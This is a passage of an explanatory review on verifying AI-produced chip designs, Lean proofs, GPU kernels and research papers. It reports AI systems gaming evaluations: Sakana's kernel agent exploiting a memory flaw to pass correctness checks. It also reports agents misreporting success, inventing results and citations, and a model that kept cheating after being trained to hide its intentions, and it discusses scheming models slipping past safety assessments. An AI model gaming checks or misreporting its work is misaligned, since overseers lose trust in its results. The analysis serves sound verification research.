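| 16-bit floating-point multiplier | 1,629 µm² | 1,343 µm² | 3.54 ns | 2.50 ns |

The generated HiFloat8 multiplier was 37% larger and took 85% longer to produce a result, so few companies would want to manufacture it as it stands. Li and colleagues suggest that engineers use the proved RTL as a starting point, since they can then check every later optimization against it.

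The proofs can miss errors in two places, the C program and the harness. The researchers wrote the HiFloat8 programs by hand, and any mistake in them would carry over into RTL that is proved equivalent to them. The harness is a file that specifies which inputs the two designs share, which outputs the checker compares and how many clock ticks the RTL may take. In FormalRTL, a language model writes this file too. If the model left out an output, the checker would not compare it, and a faulty module could pass. The system shows the model examples of good harnesses, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, so an engineer who relies on these proofs should read the harness.

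### Test scores and proof scores

Researchers usually compare how well language models write RTL by running the models' answers through tests. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) found in *NotSoTiny* that these tests can make models look far better than they are.

NotSoTiny is a set of 1,114 tasks taken from Tiny Tapeout, a program that manufactures many people's small open designs together. Each task removes one module from a real design, and a language model has to write the missing module by studying the rest. The researchers first ran the tests that came with the designs, and between 95% and 97% of the answers that were valid Verilog passed. They then used Yosys to build a miter from each answer and the original module. The best of the 11 models, Qwen3-Coder, wrote valid Verilog in 86.8% of its answers, but the checker proved only 23.4% of its answers equivalent to the originals.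 If 96% of its valid answers passed the tests, then about 83% of all its answers did.

Most of the tests could catch very few errors. In the median project, they exercised 67% of the code but contained only one assertion. A badly wrong circuit can pass a test that doesn't compare its outputs with expected values.

The proof score probably understates how many answers were useful. The models had no description of the missing module and had to guess its behavior from the surrounding design. An answer might fit that design perfectly but differ from the original on inputs that never occur there. The checker may also have failed to prove some answers that were equivalent. When the researchers first compared each original module with itself, 1,948 of the 3,062 tasks failed this check. Registers without a reset can cause such failures, as Intel's engineers found. The researchers discarded those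 tasks, but the same script may still have failed on unusual answers to the remaining 1,114.

Ghorab and colleagues note that their sequential check could also err in the other direction, because it covered only 30 clock ticks and could miss a difference that appears later. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would no doubt score higher. The large gap between the two scores is still a good reason to distrust results from tests that nobody has examined.

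### When there is only a written description

In NotSoTiny, the checker had a reference that the language model was not given. A new project often starts without a reference for either of them. An instruction such as "Average the last four readings" does not specify whether to round up or down, or what to output before four readings have arrived.

In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) measured how much natural-language descriptions leave a design's behavior unspecified. They chose five tasks from a benchmark and generated ten designs from each description. For each task, the ten designs showed between four and nine different behaviors, and at most six of the ten designs passed the benchmark's own tests.

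The researchers then had a language model turn each description into assertions and added these to the request in plain words. The number of distinct behaviors among the ten designs for each task fell to between one and three, and five to ten of the designs passed. After one round of corrections based on counterexamples, all ten designs for every task behaved alike and passed. Harder designs improved less. On parts of OR1200, an open-source processor, the share of correct designs rose from 12% to 40%.

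The added assertions can also be wrong. In a divider, a requirement about matching the widths of two numbers led the model to cut off part of the remainder that the calculation still needed. When an assertion fails, the system therefore has to decide whether the fault lies in the RTL, the description or the assertion. Some missing details are the customer's choice, such as what a divider should output for division by zero, so a model that fills them in is guessing.

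Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, instead treat agreement between models as evidence of correctness. Four models from different families (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 Coder) each write five designs from the same description. Cadence's JasperGold compares the 20 designs in pairs, and the system groups those proved equivalent. It then counts how many of the four families have a design in the largest group. An inconclusive comparison leaves two designs in separate groups unless other proofs connect them. This may cause the system to overlook a good design, but it cannot cause the system to group designs that behave differently.

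Of the 78 benchmark tasks that the researchers tried, 70 were usable. Their published totals give these results:

| Families in the largest group | Tasks | Group was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 36 | 15 |

When all four families agreed, the group was correct 94.7% of the time, whereas accepting the largest group for every task would have been right 63% of the time. But all four agreed on only 19 tasks (27%), so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 75% and 99%. The researchers present reliability as rising steadily with the number of families that agree, but the separate counts for two and three families are too small to confirm this.

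The researchers also grouped the same designs by simulation, using tests written by a language model. Four-family agreement was correct 84% of the time with tests from the Gemini or GPT model, but only 43% with tests from Claude. The RTL was the same, so the difference came entirely from the tests. One task was to design an encoder for 64b/66b, a code used on fast network links. Sixteen of the designs were right and four were wrong, but Claude's tests included no input for which the right and wrong designs gave different outputs, so all 20 were put in one group.

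The scoring makes simulation look somewhat worse than it would be in use. Alvanaki and colleagues count a group as correct only if every design in it passes the benchmark's tests. The encoder group therefore counts as a failure, although an engineer who picked one of its designs at random would get a correct one four times out of five. Groups based on proofs don't have this problem, because all their members behave the same. Even so, an engineer using simulation couldn't easily tell whether the tests were closer to the 43% kind or the 84% kind.

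Two provably equivalent designs can both be wrong. In one of the 19 tasks, all four model families produced provably equivalent designs that failed the benchmark's tests. The filter example suggests how this can happen. The one-line version is the natural way to write the filter in Verilog, so four models might well write it independently. The checker would then correctly prove the four designs equivalent, though all of them compute the wrong average. The models have probably learned from much of the same public code, and they were all given the same incomplete sentence.

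Agreement is also more common on easy tasks. Most designs for a simple request are right and therefore equivalent, while a difficult request produces many different mistakes, so the method is least likely to accept a design where engineers most need help. The 94.7% may also be slightly too high, since "correct" here means that a design passed the benchmark's tests, and NotSoTiny shows how much tests can miss.

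The result did not depend heavily on any one model. When the researchers left out each model family in turn and required the other three to agree, between 90% and 100% of the accepted groups were correct. Generating all the designs cost $14.93, not counting the price of a JasperGold license, and the comparisons took a median of 16 minutes per task. Alvanaki and colleagues propose using the method as a cheap way to decide which designs to examine first. For the other 51 tasks, an engineer still has to write a reference or good tests.

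## AI-made proofs and optimized code, checked against a reference

Two kinds of AI research output come with a better reference than most new chip designs have. Mathematicians can write a theorem as an exact statement in a formal language before anyone proves it, and programmers who want a faster version of a program can compare it with the slow one. The parts correspond to those of chip design as follows:

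| Role | Chip design | Mathematics | GPU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want | the chip's specification | the informal problem | a calculation inside an AI model |
| Reference | RTL | formal statement | simple, slow program |
| Untrusted producer | synthesis tool | AI model | AI model |
| Output | netlist | formal proof | fast program |
| Check | equivalence checker | proof assistant | tests or an equivalence checker |

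As in chip design, a pass does not show that the reference is what people wanted.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The best-known AI-made proofs of 2026 use one called Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) discuss a small theorem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that makes a good first example. In Lean, it could look like this:

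```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines are the statement that the formula is nonnegative for every real number x ≥ −1. The rest is the proof, which factors the formula into a square and x + 1. Neither factor can be negative, so their product can't be either.

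The words "ring" and "linarith" call helper programs that work out the details. Each helper has to supply a complete proof in small steps, and a small program in Lean called the kernel checks every step against a short list of logical rules. A bug in a helper can make a proof fail, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false step. The same is true of a mistake by an AI model that writes proofs.

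The kernel only checks the proof, and whoever writes the proof does the hard work of finding it. This makes the kernel more like a program that replays a SAT solver's certificate than like an equivalence checker.

A submitted file could still fail to prove the requested theorem. Lean allows a proof to fill a gap with the word "sorry" or add new axioms, and a file might prove a slightly different theorem. *Comparator*, a judging program for Lean proofs, guards against this by checking the submission against a separately stored statement. It can also run the proof through a second kernel, much as a chip designer might use a second vendor's checker. *Lean Eval*, a set of test problems for provers, writes each trusted statement once and counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution.

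### The fluid-flow proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. In the version for fluids of constant density, they read

```
du/dt + (u·∇)u  =  -∇p + ν∇²u + f        div u = 0
```

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f a force from outside, such as stirring. The famous question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The Euler equations are the same without viscosity.

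Several AI-made or AI-assisted proofs of blowup appeared within three months. OpenAI announced two of them in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, produced the others, working with Matei Coiculescu on the November Euler proof. The mathematician Terence Tao described their work in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) and *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

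| Month | Who | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | smooth |
| September | OpenAI | Euler | none |
| September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | smooth |
| November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | none |
| November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | none |

The two Navier–Stokes results are different theorems, though a headline could call both "blowup". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its Millennium Prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unbounded space (A) and in periodically repeating space (B). Under C and D, some flow with a smooth outside force breaks down, in unbounded space (C) and in periodically repeating space (D).

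OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository of its Lean proofs, lists C and D as the statements proved. They do not contradict A or B, because a fluid flow that breaks down under an external force might stay smooth without one. Blowup without a force is a stronger result. If the starting flow meets the conditions in A, such a blowup refutes A and also proves C, since a force of zero is smooth.

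Statement C of the Clay problem explicitly allows a smooth outside force, so the force alone is no reason to doubt that OpenAI solved the problem as Clay wrote it, though OpenAI's theorem should not be described as one about undisturbed fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the force the crux. It also took OpenAI's statement that it did not intend to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rated its own result.

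The word "smooth" is just as important. For any flow whose speed becomes infinite, f can be defined as whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal. The problem is hard because f must stay smooth while the speed grows without limit. If a formal statement left out that requirement, an AI model could prove it easily, and Lean would accept the proof. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.

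### Statements that came out wrong

Functions in Lean always return a value, even where mathematicians would say none exists. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 on the natural numbers. These defaults are convenient, but Bastounis and colleagues show with a constructed example that they can hide a meaningless statement.

Lean can accept a theorem about a number that the original textbook leaves undefined. Suppose the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 always solves the equation, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the Lean version takes n as 0 and r as 1, and the proof passes. Verilog designers face a similar danger when a synthesis tool fills in a value that the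 RTL leaves unspecified.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a definition of this kind makes sense, even with a machine that solves the halting problem. They conclude that no AI can guarantee faithful translations in general. Like the hardness results for circuits, this result is about the worst case. Textbooks rarely define numbers through arbitrary equations in nine or more unknowns. A careful translator can also require a proof that n exists before using it, so that a missing proof would show up as an error.

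In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. Lean users who read parts of the library objected almost at once. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate one there. Brian Nugent found that the only algebraic geometry results the library proved were already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models. The complaints that Bastounis and colleagues quote do not give an error rate for all 26 books, but they show that "verified" meant very little in the parts that people read.

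### A correct theorem with a different proof

A formal proof can differ from the one on paper even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-6 a proof of the theorem above that incorrectly factored the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product gives −1, while the formula gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors. Lean accepted the resulting proof, although the one on paper was still wrong.

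The paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof differ in similar ways. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different formula and derivation in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has confirmed the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The differences don't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether statement C is true, just as an equivalence check doesn't depend on how an engineer explains a circuit. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma about m + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

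Readability matters more in mathematics than in chip design, because mathematicians usually want to understand a proof, while engineers do not need to understand a netlist. Tao lists the November results in order of how well people have understood them. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper is "technically human-readable" and has a clear general strategy, but it still needs to be written up properly. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, made with an internal AI model, exists only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians are still extracting the strategy from it.

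### What checking a theorem costs

A group of around 10,000 OpenAI agents working at once found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean, about a fifth as long as the search. OpenAI does not say how many agents or tokens the Lean work used, so the ratio of computation could be quite different.

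Until recently, people did this work. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), well-known Lean projects, such as Peter Scholze's "liquid tensor experiment" and one by Tao and three colleagues, needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. AI now does most of that work, and the experts' remaining role depends on what they want to confirm.

Reading a proof's final statement may take very little time. A recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's AI is 13 million lines long, but the theorem can be stated in one line, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The Navier–Stokes statement takes longer to check because it depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution.

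Comparing an entire paper with its Lean version is far more work. Bastounis and colleagues call it "delicate and highly time consuming", but don't say how many hours it took. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the right passages, it described each of the two differences in just over three minutes, but they still had to compare both texts by hand. Experts checking a translated textbook cannot save time by reading only the last line, because every definition and theorem is a separate statement.

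### Testing GPU programs with a tolerance

A GPU kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's kernel, is a small program that a graphics processor runs on thousands of threads at once. GPU kernels do the arithmetic of AI models, such as multiplying matrices, so a faster kernel makes the model cheaper to run. AI models now write many optimized kernels, and programmers mostly check them by comparing their outputs on random inputs with those of a reference version, which is usually a few lines of PyTorch.

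The outputs do not have to be identical, because computers round floating-point numbers after almost every operation. In the 16-bit format, the numbers between 2048 and 4096 are two apart, so 2049 does not exist and 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

```
(2048 + 1) + 1  =  2048 + 1  =  2048
2048 + (1 + 1)  =  2048 + 2  =  2050
```

A fast kernel splits long sums among its threads, which changes the order of the additions and can change the rounded result. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit. An exact comparison would reject nearly all of them, including some that are more accurate than the reference, so programmers accept any output within a chosen tolerance.

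Random tests with a tolerance can miss bugs. Suppose the reference clips all values above 6, and an AI-written kernel omits this step to save time. If the test values are drawn from a standard normal distribution, only about one in a billion exceeds 6, so the faulty kernel will probably pass. But a trained model that uses the kernel may routinely produce values above 6.

Tests are also poor at finding data races, in which one thread reads a memory cell while another writes to it and the result depends on which happens first. In a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial, the last three of seven versions of a kernel that adds up numbers rely on groups of threads running in step. NVIDIA's software later stopped guaranteeing this, so a test of those versions could pass on one GPU and fail on another.

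### Speedups that came from the test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote GPU kernels and improved them over many rounds. The company reported that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Users who tried the published kernels soon got different results. One kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch.

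The user who measured this suspected that the kernel was picking up the reference's answer from memory. The test ran the reference first, which left the correct output in the GPU's memory. If the computer then assigned that memory to the new kernel's output, the correct answer was already there. A kernel that did only part of the work, or none, would pass the comparison and look extremely fast.

Sakana confirmed that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. It had also found other loopholes. The company tightened the test and said it would revise its paper.

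Sakana's system tried many candidates and kept those with the best scores, so it was likely to find any flaw that raised the score. A synthesis tool, by contrast, does not adjust its netlists to get past a particular checker.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which they present as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It treats every floating-point number as an exact real number, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers and tracks the memory cells each thread uses to detect races. This produces a formula for each output in terms of the inputs, and Volta checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

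Softmax, a step in most language models, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For two numbers, the simple version and an optimized one compute the first share like this:

```
simple:     e^x1 / (e^x1 + e^x2)
optimized:  e^(x1-M) / (e^(x1-M) + e^(x2-M))      M = max(x1, x2)
```

The optimized version multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−M), which cancels, so Volta can prove the two equal. They can still behave differently on a real GPU. If both inputs are 100, e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the simple version produces no usable answer, while the optimized version correctly outputs one half. Volta's proof does not cover this difference, and in another pair of kernels the optimized version could be the one that fails.

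Volta took 46 seconds to prove that a convolution kernel written by a language model matched its reference. The kernel had gone through 13 rounds of optimization and ran at 180% of PyTorch's speed. Volta took 42 to 53 seconds to check each of three matrix multiplications written by Anthropic's Claude Code, and under three minutes for the hardest case in the study. Checking a kernel probably takes much less time than writing, running and improving it over many rounds. Volta also rejected the last three kernels in the NVIDIA tutorial, each in about a millisecond.

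Driscoll and colleagues limit Volta to kernels whose array sizes, thread counts and memory addresses are known in advance. Volta does not support square roots. It also compares only one block of threads from each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way.

Another method gives a probability instead of a proof. It runs both programs on random whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. This arithmetic has no rounding, so the test can require exact equality. If the outputs are different polynomials of degree d, they agree at a random point with probability at most d divided by the prime. For degree 3 and a prime near two billion, this probability is less than two in a billion, and repeating the test makes it far smaller. Mirage, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that searches for faster GPU code, uses such a test. The test does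 not suit clipping, because remainders have no meaningful order. It also checks the formula rather than the behavior of real threads.

### Lean proofs for GPU kernels

In 2025, checkers based on AI-written proofs could prove equivalence only for the simplest kernels. *ProofWright* (2025) describes a system that proved 74% of a language model's kernels free of memory errors and races, but proved equivalence only for some kernels that process each element separately. The system took about three minutes per kernel on average.

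A year later, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) went much further with *LARK*, in which AI agents write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference. A fixed program translates the kernel into Lean, operation by operation. LARK first requires a proof that no two threads can interfere with each other. An agent then groups the operations into larger segments and proves that the grouping doesn't change what the kernel computes. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute what the reference does. Lean checks each proof, so a mistake by an agent makes a proof fail.

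The theorem must hold whatever else the GPU's memory contains at the start, so a kernel that relied on an answer left over in memory, as Sakana's apparently did, could not pass.

The strongest model on each set of tasks proved most of the kernels:

| Kernels | Model | Proved | Average input tokens per proof | Average output tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 315 million | 8.1 million |
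| Several operations combined | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 107 million | 1.7 million |

The two failures were inconclusive because the agents ran out of attempts or budget without finding anything wrong. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a bug. A sound system should do that, so the share of correct kernels it can prove is more informative.

The researchers then took ten kernels from widely used open-source software. LARK proved nine and rejected the tenth for a real data race. One thread read a cell that another was writing but discarded the value, so the race was harmless and testing would not have revealed it. The researchers had to adapt the kernels first, so each theorem covers the adapted kernel rather than the one people run. Nine of the ten adaptations changed some behavior, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32 bits.

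Engineers who use LARK also have to trust its description of the GPU, which the researchers tested against real hardware, and its translation of the PyTorch reference into Lean. An AI agent writes that translation and only tests check it, so a mistake like those in Meta's textbooks could enter there. LARK leaves rounding and overflow to ordinary tests and does not guarantee that a kernel stays within its allocated memory.

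Zhang and colleagues do not compare these costs with the cost of generating the kernels. But a 300-line kernel is only several thousand tokens long, while the average proof for the combined operations took 1.7 million output tokens and many more input tokens. The proof probably costs far more than writing a first version, the reverse of OpenAI's experience with Navier–Stokes. A company would have reason to pay for a proof mainly when the kernel will run for a long time on many machines. It would pay once per kernel, since LARK saves each proof as a separate Lean project that anyone can recheck without repeating the search.

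## AI-made research that has no reference to check against

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes language models more honest. The agent asked a model trained the old way and one trained the new way 500 questions each, and false answers fell from 20% to 12%. Nobody has RTL or a Lean statement to compare this result with, because if someone already had an exact description of what the experiment should find, they wouldn't need to run it.

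Even if the numbers are right, the conclusion may be wrong. The new model may simply say "I don't know" more often, or it may be honest about trivia but not about its own mistakes. A safety assessment is even harder to check, because it combines many such results into an estimate of how likely a model is to do serious harm, and nobody can look up the correct probability.

### What a program can still check

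A program can check some parts of the honesty study exactly. It can rerun the agent's code on the same data to see whether the result is again 12%, and it can look up every cited paper.

AI agents already do much of this work well. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and code behind 54 papers and asked for 221 specific results. Claude Code got 93.4% of them right. The researchers had kept only results that came out identical in three of their own runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because material was missing. Because of this selection, the score measures how well the agent reproduces results, not how reliable social science is.

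Claude Code identified all ten impossible tasks when it had only the data and code. When it also had the published paper, its accuracy on them fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the reported number instead of saying that it could not compute one.

Mechanical checks catch errors that experts miss. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an examination of 300 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. An agent's own report cannot replace a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification.

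*OmniScientist* (2026) describes an automated researcher that cannot finish a stage of its work until a program accepts the result. Over 36 runs, only one rejection concerned a number with no source. Two thirds of the rejections concerned the choice of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses, and the draft presented one that was not statistically significant as a finding. But the check on numbers was lenient, requiring only 60% of them to appear in the program's real output.

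None of these checks can establish that the 500 questions measure honesty. *ScientistOne* (2026) lists as unsolved even the smaller problem of checking whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, note that an agent can reproduce a published plot perfectly without replicating the study. It might, for example, hard-code the expected curve.

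### How errors could escape notice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that checking could fail when AI agents automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. They examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is not scheming, meaning that it does not secretly pursue a goal of its own. They argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so the steps in its argument need support from elsewhere.

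The argument begins with the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if experts agree on whether the result is correct, as with proving a theorem, and fuzzy if reasonable experts can disagree, as with deciding what an experiment implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people cannot define exactly what a bus looks like, but they reliably recognize one in a photo. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues believe alignment research has many of them.

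Trials of peer review give this step some support. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training them helped little. But this does not show that the errors they miss tend to favor the same conclusion, a pattern that would do much more damage to a safety assessment.

The next step is about training. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages errors that reviewers notice and does little about the rest. In this invented example, reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones:

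| Situation | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Training removes the errors that reviewers catch | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |
| Training turns most obvious errors into subtle ones | 5 | 95 | 14 | 86 |

If training removes errors, the research improves, because reviewers miss 41 errors instead of 50. However, they catch only 18% of the remaining errors, down from 50%, so a favorable review means less than it did. If training disguises errors, the research itself also becomes less reliable.

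So the argument depends heavily on whether training removes errors or hides them. One experiment, by Baker and colleagues, suggests that it hides them. Carlsmith reports in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that a model trained not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning stopped expressing them but continued to cheat on tasks. The finding concerns cheating, and nobody seems to have measured the same effect for honest mistakes in research.

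Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that leaves a file named "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can read it. Reviewers might not think to look for this, but the paper doesn't estimate how often they would miss such mistakes.

### Many results with one weakness

Copies of one AI model share their weights and training data, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, a standard formula gives

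```
independent votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) * r)
```

where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two votes if r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

Correct papers can also add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a safety team starts with a probability of 50% that the model is scheming, and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the probability is

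```
0.9 * 0.1%  +  0.1 * 50%  =  about 5.1%
```

The true risk is about 50 times the team's estimate, although no paper misreports its results. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower the risk. Similarly, more bad netlists pass when a synthesizer and a checker share code.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to human research too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because agents have more in common than people do and can produce far more papers. Engineers can map known dependencies as a network and include them in the calculation, but the danger comes from dependencies that nobody has noticed.

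In most fields, later work eventually exposes mistakes. The argument's last step is that alignment research cannot count on this, because a wrong assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. The argument is therefore much stronger for safety assessments than for research in general. A wrong paper on compressing language models wastes time and money, but other researchers can correct it.

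### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because a reader can judge research by examining the work itself (output-focused evaluation) or by examining whoever or whatever produced it (process-focused evaluation). Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider the reputation of the physicists who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Chip designers use both methods. An equivalence check examines the output, one netlist at a time, while Lööw's proof about the synthesis tool Lutsig covers every netlist the tool produces.

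AI can help people judge outputs, for example by splitting a review into smaller tasks or by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how much these methods will help, and doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new work in string theory, however finely someone divided the task.

Judging the process means predicting how an agent will behave on work that people cannot check. Researchers might train an agent on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty 3, where they cannot mark the answers. They can also examine the model's internals for signs of its goals. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure how well an ability carries over to tasks whose results cannot be judged. This is true of the step from difficulty 2 to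 3, but success on the step from 1 to 2 is still evidence, and that evidence is stronger if the hardest problems resemble the easier ones.

Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to design products and discover drugs need to tell good work from bad. Two economics societies have already arranged to add assessments from Refine, a paid AI reviewer, to their journals' submission process (Litvak, 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). But Carlsmith thinks this pressure has limits, because a failed product does less harm than a failed safety assessment, and good methods may arrive too late for alignment research.

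How well people can judge research also depends on its type. Carlsmith distinguishes three types: work that improves a measurable score, ordinary science, and conceptual work such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future. People have a good record of judging ordinary science because they can keep correcting their mistakes with experiments and mathematics. Their record is much weaker on conceptual questions, where they can only think and argue. Carlsmith places much alignment research in ordinary science, but regards a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, as partly conceptual.

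AI researchers can get experimental feedback that chip designers lack before manufacture, when they can simulate a chip but not measure it. A researcher who doubts the honesty result can run the trained model on new questions the same afternoon and examine its internals. Carlsmith considers this quick feedback an advantage even over biology, where experiments take longer. It helps with each study, but the decision to release a powerful model is more like sending a chip to the factory, because the most important evidence comes afterwards.

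### How AI-made papers fare under inspection

The largest expert review of AI-made papers so far found few good ones. FARS, an automated research system, wrote 166 machine-learning papers in a 417-hour public run that cost about $1,120 per paper. *FARS* (2026) reports that 55 volunteers reviewed 140 of them on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means "accept". Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, the highest score anyone gave, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, only 2 averaged 6.

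The expert reviewers could inspect the code and logs, and they flagged integrity problems, such as invented results or citations, in 39 papers. They rated presentation above soundness and contribution, and 93% of the reviews criticized the experiments. The system's builders recruited the reviewers, so this was not an independent test. Even so, the experts gave the papers an average score of 3.23, compared with 5.00 from an AI reviewer.

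Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. One AI reviewer scored only the manuscripts. Three other AI reviewers also saw the code and logs, and the researchers inspected each paper themselves:

| Agent | Score from manuscript | Score with code and logs | Papers whose results did not match the files | Papers with invented references |
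|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers matched the average human ICLR submission's score of 5.42. After the files were inspected, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. The scores with and without the files came from different reviewers, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

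*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-made research, half of it sound and half with hidden flaws in its methods. When auditors had only the manuscript, they were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When they had records of how the agents had worked, they were right 81.5% of the time.

These results favor Carlsmith's second route. Records of the work show faults that can't be seen in the finished paper, and readers can tell a lot about a paper's references just from knowing which agent wrote it. The agents in both sets of papers date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. But a better agent might also write more convincing papers, which would make its records even more important.

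### Finding planted errors

Researchers can create a reference for testing reviewers by planting errors in a good paper and recording them, but this doesn't provide a reference for checking research itself. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93.

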